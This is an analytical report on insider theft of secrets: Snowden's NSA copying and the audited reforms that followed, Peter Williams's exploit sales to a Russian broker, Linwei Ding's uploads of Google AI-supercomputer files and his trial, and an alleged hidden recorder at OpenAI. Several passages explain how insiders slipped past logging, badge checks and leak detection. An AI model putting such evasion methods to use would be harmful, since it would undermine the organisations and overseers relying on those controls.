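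In March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst of foreign computer networks. The new job gave him access to more documents, but he could not copy them from his new desk, so he drove twenty minutes to his old building after hours to do it, although he had no work there. In May he told his supervisor that he needed medical leave, and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June, two days before the first newspaper story appeared. He flew on to Moscow later that month and received asylum in Russia.

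From its reconstruction of his copying, the US government estimates that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents. This figure does not measure how many he read, gave to journalists or passed to a foreign state. The House Intelligence Committee thought that even Snowden probably did not know everything he had taken. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned fewer than 1,500 of the documents, less than 0.1 percent. Snowden has denied sharing the full collection with anyone. The committee quotes a senior Russian parliamentarian who said in 2016 that Snowden "did share intelligence" with his government, but the public version of its report contains little else to settle the question.

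### Whistleblower or disgruntled employee

Snowden said that he acted to protect privacy. He said his breaking point was the March 2013 testimony to Congress in which James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, denied that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans. But Snowden's mass copying began on 12 July 2012, eight months earlier.

The House committee called Snowden a "disgruntled employee" in *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), which announced its unanimous vote to adopt the review. In June 2012 he had installed a software update that crashed servers at several NSA sites. He then quarrelled by email with the manager who complained, included a senior executive in the exchange and received a reprimand. He started copying files about three weeks later (the committee says two).

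The dates cast doubt on Snowden's account of his breaking point, but they do not show that resentment was his real motive. One colleague from an earlier posting remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance, while a colleague in Hawaii thought he had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work. He could have been both angry with his managers and sincerely worried about privacy.

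The committee says that Snowden was not a whistleblower, because the law protects people who take secrets to Congress or an inspector general, and he went to the press. Snowden told the European Parliament that he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence of this. He also argued that a contractor who complained would have faced retaliation. The committee answers that a Defense Department regulation protected him, but concedes that the main whistleblower statute for intelligence staff did not explicitly forbid reprisals, so a contractor could reasonably have doubted that he was safe.

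The security expert Bruce Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, called leaking "the civil disobedience of our age". The committee objects that people who practise civil disobedience stay to face the courts. Snowden's defenders can point to a federal appeals court's 2015 ruling that the law did not authorise the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which the public knew about because of him. Congress also ended the programme in that form.

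The House committee says most of the files Snowden took concerned military and intelligence matters with no bearing on Americans' privacy. It expects the cost of repairing the damage to reach billions of dollars. Even someone who thinks Snowden was right to expose the telephone programme could ask why he needed to take so many other files.

### What the NSA promised, and what auditors found

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress on 18 June 2013 that about 1,000 system administrators had the kind of access Snowden had used. Most of them were contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013). Alexander said the agency was working on a two-person rule for administrators. In August he said it would cut their number by about 90% and automate much of their work, according to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013).

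Doing both would have been hard without a lot of automation, because pairing people up takes more staff time. Schneier doubted that automation could replace 90% of an administrator's job. He also thought that an agency with so much computing power would always need thousands of administrators, and that some of them would be whistleblowers.

The NSA drew up 40 reforms under the name "Secure the Net" and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven reforms that seemed especially important for controlling insiders. Auditors visited four sites and reported in August 2016.

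| Reform | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into levels of access | Done |
| Count the administrators | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Add a second login check for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users still lacked it |
| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not done effectively |
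| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done; the number rose |

Government Executive (2017) summarised this as four of seven steps implemented, which is generous, since two of the four were incomplete.

The NSA's failure to reduce the number of people with extra access began with poor records. "Privileged users" are people with more access than normal work requires, including administrators. The NSA had listed them in a spreadsheet kept by hand, but no longer had it when the auditors asked for it. Its list of people who could move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak.

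In the second half of 2013 the NSA withdrew some users' privileges and made them reapply with a justification, which was a sensible way to find out who needed access. But it reported the resulting total as a reduction without a reliable earlier figure to compare it with, and the total then kept growing. It did much the same with removable media. The government redacted the numbers in the public version of the audit, so outsiders cannot tell how far the NSA fell short of Alexander's 90%.

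NSA officials replied that they had acted urgently after the leak and made extensive progress quickly while keeping a vast network running. They also said that nobody could eliminate insider risk. The auditors agreed on that point but thought the agency could have done more. Two years later, the NSA's own inspector general was still finding unimplemented plans for multi-person access to data centres, according to a news article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list.

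Locking the machine rooms would not have stopped Snowden, because he did his copying from a desk. A more relevant reform on the NSA's list required two people for any transfer of data to removable media. The House committee believes that this and a few other simple changes would have drastically reduced what he took, or stopped him altogether. That seems right if the second person had looked at what he was copying. But several colleagues had trusted him with their credentials, and another had accepted his explanation for why his drive was so full. One of them might well have approved a transfer without checking. He would still have needed approval repeatedly over many months, and each request would have increased the chance that someone would ask to see the files.

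### Peter Williams sells exploits to a Russian broker

An exploit is software that uses a flaw in a phone or computer to break into it. The most valuable ones use "zero-days", flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about. Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the American government and its allies. The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker* describes Peter Williams, an Australian whose title was general manager, as the division's former leader.

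Williams had the background for the job. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined one of the two small companies that became Trenchant.

Between 2022 and 2025 Williams used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components. He sent them through encrypted channels to a Russian broker that openly advertises itself as a supplier to the Russian government, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Uren names the broker as Operation Zero, which says it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO. ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026) dates the last thefts to August 2025, about two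 months before he pleaded guilty.

Williams signed several contracts with the broker that provided a payment for each sale and further payments for supporting the product afterwards. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency in total, and he spent his proceeds on property, holidays, watches and jewellery. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, nearly nine times the most he could have earned.

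On 29 October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* states that he also had to give up $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker on the day of the sentencing.

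Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, although he had supplied a company that serves the Russian state. The judge said he had acknowledged harming the intelligence services of the United States and Australia. Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney in Washington, said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. She had said earlier that hackers had probably used them against many victims, but the department did not identify any in either of its announcements.

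According to news reports, Williams oversaw Trenchant's internal inquiry into a leak of its products while he was selling them himself. The Justice Department's announcements do not mention an inquiry. If the reports are right, he could see which leads the company was following and steer suspicion towards someone else. Robert Hanssen had to search the FBI's files to find out whether it suspected him, but Williams would have known from running the inquiry.

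### The administrator and the general manager

Snowden and Williams both took files that were useful as soon as someone copied them. Enriching uranium with A. Q. Khan's centrifuge drawings took years, but a newspaper could print Snowden's documents within days, and a hacker could run one of Williams's exploits immediately. Someone with enough computers could also use stolen model weights right away.

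Exploits need some upkeep, which may be why the Russian broker agreed to pay Williams for support, and they can stop working. If Trenchant had learned of a theft early, it or its government customers could have told the manufacturer about the flaw, and an update would have made the stolen copy useless on every device that installed it. The update would also have destroyed Trenchant's own product. The NSA had no comparable way to make a stolen document worthless, though it could change the methods the document described.

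Snowden's copying came to light within a year because he wanted the public to see what he had taken. Williams had to keep his theft secret to go on being paid, and it lasted about three years. A company that judges its security by whether its secrets have appeared in the press would miss someone like Williams.

A two-person rule would also have worked differently for the two men. Snowden had unusually wide technical access but was a junior contractor, so a colleague could have refused him at little risk. At Trenchant, the second person would probably have been one of Williams's subordinates. An engineer who doubted a request from Williams, the general manager, would have had to challenge the person who controlled their pay and promotion, and might have assumed that he had a good reason.

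The Air Force does not let the entry controller count as a partner, which keeps one of its checks separate from the team inside the zone. That separation is harder to arrange in a small company where everyone reports to the same manager. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially strong reviews of the people who know most about an organisation's defences. For Williams, such a review would have had to come from L3Harris or a government customer. The reviewer would have needed enough technical skill to understand what Williams was copying, and a job that did not depend on him.

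## Linwei Ding and the files taken from Google

Peter Williams ran the division he stole from, but insiders with less authority can also take valuable secrets. Linwei Ding, a mid-level software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers for nearly a year, and Google took almost eight more months to find out. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted of economic espionage involving AI, but a judge overturned that part of the verdict in August.

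### How the files left Google

Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip design companies before joining Google in 2019. He wrote software for its data centres. Large AI models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work among thousands of chips and use software to coordinate them. Google uses graphics processors (GPUs), which it buys, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs itself.

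The Wire China, which reported on the trial, describes Ding as a diligent notetaker who pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into a notes program on his work laptop. On 21 May 2022 he converted 129 of these notes into new documents and uploaded them to a personal account. He had uploaded nearly 600 by the end of July and continued until the following spring.

The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, and claimed that 105 of them, totaling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets. The "more than two thousand pages" in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to these 105 documents.

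The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three cover TPUs, from the chip's internal specifications to the software that manages groups of chips. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software, and two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between computers. None includes model weights.

### Two undisclosed companies

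Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since August 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies there, without success. In May 2022, the month of the first upload, he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. In June, Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, plus a bonus and shares.

That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal website. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. When asked about confidentiality, he replied that it covered the documents but not "knowledge" once a person had left the job. He was partly right, because engineers can generally take their skills to a new employer, but a trade secret remains a trade secret even if someone has memorised it.

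Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 and helped Rongshu look for investors. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for running large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company, although his contract barred outside work that competed with Google's business.

He also misled his investors. MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds start-ups, asked him for professional references. Prosecutors said Ding set up a false email account in the name of a Google vice-president who had never met him, then downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a scheduled reference call. It is unclear whether the call took place. Prosecutors also said that his demonstration video showed Google's technology. MiraclePlus accepted him, and on 24 November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that Zhisuan would "replicate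 and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

### Why Google missed it

Google logged file transfers, ran software to detect data leaving its network and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. But Ding was allowed to read the material, and he uploaded new documents made from his notes instead of the original files. The US Department of Justice said this helped him avoid immediate detection. Investigators eventually found the uploads in Google's logs, but apparently no one had had a reason to look for them earlier.

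On three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make him appear to be at work. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the colleague as one of Ding's former interns. If Ding was also logging in from China, Google's location check should have flagged the mismatch, but the indictment mentions no such alert.

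Google had its best chance to catch him that same month. On 2 December he uploaded 66 more files to a different personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the company worried that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, called him by video on 8 December, at nine in the morning in California and one in the morning in China. Fuller later testified that Ding's room was very dark.

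Ding said he was keeping a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed an affidavit saying he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case. Searching Ding's full upload history that day would probably have revealed the other thousand-odd files, since that is how Google found them three weeks later. By then he had downloaded the secrets to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned.

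On 29 December 2023 Google learned from a tip that Ding had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, so it cut off his access and searched his logs. FBI agents broke down his door on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and took his passport. They arrested him in March at his home in Newark, California, on four counts of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). Prosecutors later replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret.

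### Trade secret theft and economic espionage

Both offences involve taking, copying or passing on a trade secret without permission, and they differ mainly in the state of mind prosecutors must prove. Theft of trade secrets requires that the person meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage requires that the person knew or intended that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a foreign "instrumentality", meaning an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns or controls.

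The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine for each count of theft, and fifteen years and $5 million for each count of economic espionage.

Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts because no government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in 2025, ruling that the law contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. An engineer can therefore commit economic espionage alone, without any government's knowledge. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the later acquittal to a failure to prove that Ding was working for China, but prosecutors did not have to prove that.

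Chhabria doubted the espionage charges from the start. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, he said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. When he let the charges go to trial that June, he called the claim that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself "dubious".

### A guilty verdict, partly overturned

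The trial took place in San Francisco in January 2026. Prosecutors argued that Ding wanted Zhisuan to succeed by working with the Chinese state. In autumn 2023 he had met a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials in Chongqing. His slides cited government policies on AI. He had also applied to a Shanghai talent programme, writing that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at an international level. The US Department of Justice said the evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

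The defence replied that Ding had taken notes and started a business, and that prosecutors had not connected the two. It also argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as secrets, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. Prosecutors had said in the indictment, however, that Google restricted the secrets to staff whose work related to them. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

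Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria rejected their claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, and on 29 June he upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files.

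The espionage counts depended on when Ding formed his plan to work with state bodies. He uploaded the secrets between spring 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with those bodies came from the following autumn. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that at a hearing in May, prosecutor Casey Boome said it would be remarkable to rule out that Ding already had in mind, months earlier, what he later did. Chhabria replied that it was "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intent in spring from what he did in November. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Boome argued at a second hearing in June that a jury could reasonably date the plan to as early as May 2022.

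Prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer, and called the download a different means of committing the same crime. He was certainly courting state customers by then, and the statute lists downloading among the prohibited acts. Chhabria did not see how moving files Ding had already stolen could be a new theft. He added, according to Courthouse News, that the government had never presented it to the jury as one. The indictment supports this last point, because none of its 14 counts covers any date after 17 April 2023.

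On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes him as calling the case "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) quotes passages in which Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the Chinese government or showed that Ding planned to give it the secrets. At most, he wrote, Ding intended by late 2023 "to make money off the Chinese government".

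The remark about money is debatable. A state-owned company that buys a supercomputer benefits from having one, and Ding presumably knew that. But even if Chhabria was wrong about this, the timing problem would remain, and it seems decisive. Someone who steals files for his own business and only later thinks of selling to a state has not necessarily committed economic espionage. If Ding had handed the files to a state-owned customer, prosecutors could probably have charged him with a new offence, because the statute also covers delivering a secret. But they had no evidence that he sent the files to anyone.

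Prosecutors have struggled before to prove a benefit to the Chinese state. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports that another San Francisco judge acquitted the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage, more than five years after the US Commerce Department blacklisted it as a threat to national security.

### Sentence, sanctions and appeal

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Chhabria may have deliberately kept the prison term under a year,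 because a theft sentence of a full year can make deportation of a foreign national almost automatic.

On 19 October, the State Department announced sanctions on five Chinese entities. VOA Chinese (2026) lists them as Zhisuan; the company that manages MiraclePlus; two of its venture funds; and a firm that one of the funds owns. The government acted under a 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The law applies even if the thief did not intend to help a foreign state, so the August acquittal did not prevent the sanctions.

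The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, but do not freeze assets. They are probably a greater problem for MiraclePlus, which may want American money for its funds, than for Ding's start-up, because he has been convicted in California. Ding also deceived MiraclePlus, at least about his reference. Rongshu, which offered him a job in the month after his first upload, is not on the list.

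Ding was appealing his conviction by then, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government can also appeal against the August ruling. To win, it would have to show that a reasonable jury could have found the required intent on the evidence at trial. The appeal court could then restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

### What the files were worth to Zhisuan

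According to Bloomberg Government, prosecutors argued that the documents spared Ding much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google ten years and millions of dollars. The defence said he never used them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he opened the notes after uploading them, although he downloaded them in December.

Zhisuan could not have done much with the documents on its own. It had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. To use the TPU designs, it would have needed a team of chip engineers and a factory able to make advanced chips. The documents on GPU systems were more practical because a company can buy GPUs, but Zhisuan did not have the money. In early 2023 Ding and Yuan were planning to buy Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, which the United States had already barred from export to China, and hoped to raise $5 million to $8 million. At a typical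 price of about $30,000 for an H100, $8 million would have bought fewer than 270. A cluster of ten thousand, the size Ding advertised, would have cost about $300 million.

Chinese employers and investors also had doubts. One company's technical staff told the recruiter that Google built most of its own infrastructure, so people who had worked there might struggle elsewhere. Three prominent investment firms turned Ding and Yuan down in April 2023, and one wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding already had thousands of pages of such detail in his account, but he may have been afraid to show them, or they may not have answered the firm's question.

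The files would have been far more useful to an organisation that already had chips and engineers. Zhisuan's list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned maker of supercomputers. Sugon's engineers could have compared Google's design choices with their own and avoided some expensive mistakes. They would have learned more if Ding had explained the documents, since he had worked on such systems and had some of the tacit knowledge that A. Q. Khan's customers lacked. The likely damage was therefore small while the files were in a personal account, but it could have grown quickly if he had found a capable partner.

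### Anthony Levandowski and deterrence

Google had lost files to one of its own engineers before. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on its self-driving car project, downloaded more than 14,000 files in December 2015 and resigned the next month. He founded a self-driving truck company, Otto, which Uber agreed to buy in 2016 for a reported $680 million. Google's car project, by then a separate company called Waymo, sued Uber. They settled in 2018, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

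Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts in 2019. He pleaded guilty to one, over a document that tracked the project's progress, and in August 2020 Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Alsup rejected home confinement because he thought it would encourage other brilliant engineers to steal. But he let Levandowski wait until the pandemic had eased before going to prison, and President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence.

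| Person | What they took | Prison sentence | Payments ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski | Over 14,000 files; convicted over one | 18 months, none served | $756,499 restitution, $95,000 fine |
| Linwei Ding | 1,255 documents, 105 of them alleged secrets | One year minus a day | Nearly $190,000 restitution, plus a fine |
| Chenguang Gong | Over 3,600 files, including missile-detection technology | 46 months | $77,408 restitution, $100,000 fine |
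| Peter Williams | At least eight exploit components | 87 months | $1.3 million, cryptocurrency and property |

The US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* announced Gong's sentence. Gong took technology developed for the American government, and Williams sold to a Russian broker. The two Google engineers took commercial secrets and got much lighter sentences. Chhabria also seems to have thought little of Ding as a criminal, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

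An engineer at a frontier laboratory who looked up these cases might well conclude that stealing from an employer carries a modest risk of a short sentence. Both men also faced other consequences. Levandowski lost his job at Uber and filed for bankruptcy after a court confirmed that he owed Google $179 million in a separate contract dispute, and Ding spent more than two years under prosecution. Still, the possible rewards were large, and in Levandowski's case enormous.

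Longer prison sentences might not change much, because deterrence also depends on how likely a thief thinks he is to be caught. Waymo and Google both found out by luck. Waymo said it learned of Uber's design when a supplier mistakenly copied Waymo on an email, and Google learned of Zhisuan because Ding had pitched it in public and someone passed that on. If the tip had come ten days later, Ding would have been in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and the maximum sentence would hardly have mattered.

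Ding worried about punishment. In autumn 2023 he told a colleague at Zhisuan that he would not dare return to the United States for some time, but he went back. By then he had taken nearly all the files. Asking him promptly about the first 129 uploads, in May 2022, would probably have done more to stop him than the threat of a longer prison sentence.

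## The hidden recorder at OpenAI

US prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, hid a recorder in a meeting room used by the company's executives. A theft of this kind would leave no record like the upload logs that let Google reconstruct what Linwei Ding had taken. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence, most of which comes from an FBI agent's affidavit and prosecutors' later filings.

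### Two recorders and an arrest

OpenAI staff found the first device on or about 30 September 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). It was behind a television in a San Francisco conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into one of the set's USB ports. OpenAI worked out that it had been there for about two days.

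Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, gives further details from the affidavit. The device was a thumb-sized circuit board made by a company in Shenzhen, with a microphone and a memory card. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife asked for help building a continuous audio recorder. They asked for help encrypting the memory card and making the USB connection "power-only", so the board could draw electricity from the television without exchanging data with it. They also asked about a second and a third unit. The FBI attributes the requests to Alfozan partly because the account shared identifiers with his. His wife faces no charge.

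About six weeks earlier, the FBI says, he had asked OpenAI's internal AI assistant which meeting rooms could hold six or more people and where outside partners usually met. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room where the recorder was found.

Security cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near that room on ten days in September. On the 28th he was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m., and the recorder's software was compiled that day. The room itself had no camera until after the discovery. On 5 October the new camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes this footage as showing him planting the device, but staff had found it five days earlier. Unless there is other footage, a jury would have to infer from circumstantial evidence that he planted it.

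Also on 5 October, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff searched it, found his wallet, his ID and a second board of the same make, and removed the board. He collected the bag the next day and reported that someone had stolen a credit card, about $500 in cash and several other items, but he did not list the board among them.

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He faces a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. This charge is easier to prove than the economic espionage charges on which a judge acquitted Ding, because an attempt is enough and prosecutors do not have to show that the conversations were secret or that anyone else would benefit. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, which is probably why prosecutors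 stress that he was absent from many of the meetings.

### The files on his computer

In October it was unclear whether the recorder had captured anything. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of its files. The Department of Justice said the contents were encrypted, but the FBI agent wrote only that they "may have been" encrypted.

By November prosecutors had also found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", and prosecutors wrote that many involved "discussions of what may be trade secrets". At least one recording included representatives of a foreign government, Focal News reports. Prosecutors also say they found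 AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content.

If those dates are right, the device behind the television was in place for only about two days before staff found it, so it cannot have made most of the recordings. Alfozan may have used another board or a phone, or OpenAI may have the installation date wrong. The company has said it has evidence that he planned to place other listening devices around the office.

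### Saudi contacts and two sets of tickets

Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) quotes a May 2026 message to him: "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" He replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. They also say he was in contact with the Saudi communications ministry. CNBC describes him as a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm.

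It is legal to make or accept a foreign job offer. According to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026), Alfozan told the royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested and was his to keep. That sounds like an ordinary career plan, although he could also have been making secret recordings.

Alfozan, his wife and their infant son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. Prosecutors said he had been "mere days" from fleeing. His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the devices were allegedly installed, and that the family planned to spend his roughly two-month paternity leave there.

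The day after his arrest, his wife and son left the country on one-way tickets that, prosecutors allege, a Saudi military official booked and paid for. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that the seats were in business class.

The defence's point about timing was stronger in October than it is now. If Alfozan was asking about meeting rooms in August and recording from early September, he may have started before he bought the tickets, even if he bought them more than two weeks before 28 September. The paternity leave is a better answer because it does not depend on when the recording began. The later tickets are weak evidence of his own plans, since someone else bought them while he was in custody. It is unusual for a military official to pay for the flight, even though governments do help citizens' families get home, and the payment suggests that somebody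 in Riyadh took an interest in him.

His lawyers also pointed to his ties to the United States. He had lived there for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and been a permanent resident since 2020. He had a citizenship interview scheduled for November, which would have fallen during a two-month trip starting on 12 October, though he could have flown back for it.

### The argument over bail

The bail hearing addressed whether Alfozan would return for his trial, not whether he was guilty. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. On 19 October magistrate judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail after finding a "significant" risk that he would not return, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

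Alfozan had offered to put up about $1 million, almost everything he owned. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had also offered to cover his entire bond, whatever the amount. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse asked whether this would hold even at $10 million and said the offer "seems like a blank check". A bond discourages defendants from fleeing because they would lose money, but Tse worried that Saudi Arabia would reimburse Alfozan if he fled. The consulate's offer therefore probably hurt him.

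Alfozan's lawyers asked for his release again in November. They said in their motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed the investigation was complete. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he was to pay half, with three long-term friends guaranteeing the rest. His friends would therefore also lose money if he fled, although a government willing to reimburse him could reimburse them too.

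"There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said at the hearing. He seems to have meant that prosecutors had not shown Alfozan was spying for Saudi Arabia, which they do not need to prove to convict him of the recording. The Jerusalem Post took the remark more broadly, to mean that prosecutors had not shown enough proof that he was spying on OpenAI at all.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports their argument that he still had as little incentive to stay as when Tse first detained him. They have a point, because he has ties to Riyadh even if the espionage case is weak. But he faces at most five years, and perhaps much less, so he has less reason to flee than if he expected an espionage charge. His lawyer said he was complying with all the conditions of his release.

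Such a motion normally goes to a district judge, who considers the question afresh. The court scheduled the hearing for the afternoon of 3 December, and its outcome was still unclear two days later. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

### Motive and direction

By the October hearing, prosecutors had not said why they think Alfozan wanted the recordings. Five days before the hearing, Constantin (2026) noted in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that nobody had alleged that a foreign government directed him. Officials had nevertheless presented the arrest as a counterintelligence success. The US attorney called it "a matter of national security", and the director of national intelligence used the announcement to praise the new Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force.

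Alfozan allegedly had links to a foreign government, a future employer and an investor, all of whom could be interested in recordings of OpenAI's leaders. Those links are not evidence that he sold the recordings. He might have wanted them to make himself more valuable in his next job, much as Ding took Google's files while planning his own business, or he might have had some other reason. The failed prosecutions under the China Initiative are a good reason not to treat foreign contacts as proof of spying.

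The recorder is slight evidence against close direction by a state. OpenAI called it sophisticated and said it was designed to evade detection, but anyone can buy the board, and according to the FBI, Alfozan worked out the software with a chatbot in the same week that he installed the recorder. A competent intelligence service would presumably have given its agent a finished device and told him not to use his wife's account. He could still have been collecting material to offer to a state later.

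### Why file security would not have stopped it

In October, before prosecutors disclosed the files on Alfozan's computer, OpenAI said nobody had taken model weights, source code or customer data. The claim is plausible for the recorder itself, which could only capture sound and, if the allegations hold, was meant to record conversations.

The usual protections for files, such as access controls and egress limits, would have been useless against the hidden recorder. A recorder with its own memory card can record a meeting without access to documents or the network, and its owner can carry the card out in a pocket. A two-person rule would not have helped either, because nobody needs permission to overhear a meeting.

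People in the room discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Executives talk about which approaches worked and which failed, and a rival who knew that could avoid spending months on the wrong one. A listener would still miss most of the detail an engineer needs, because executives are unlikely to read code aloud. But RAND's experts had warned that an algorithmic insight can be small enough to overhear at a party. A recording would also preserve the exact words, so a rival wouldn't have to rely on an eavesdropper's memory.

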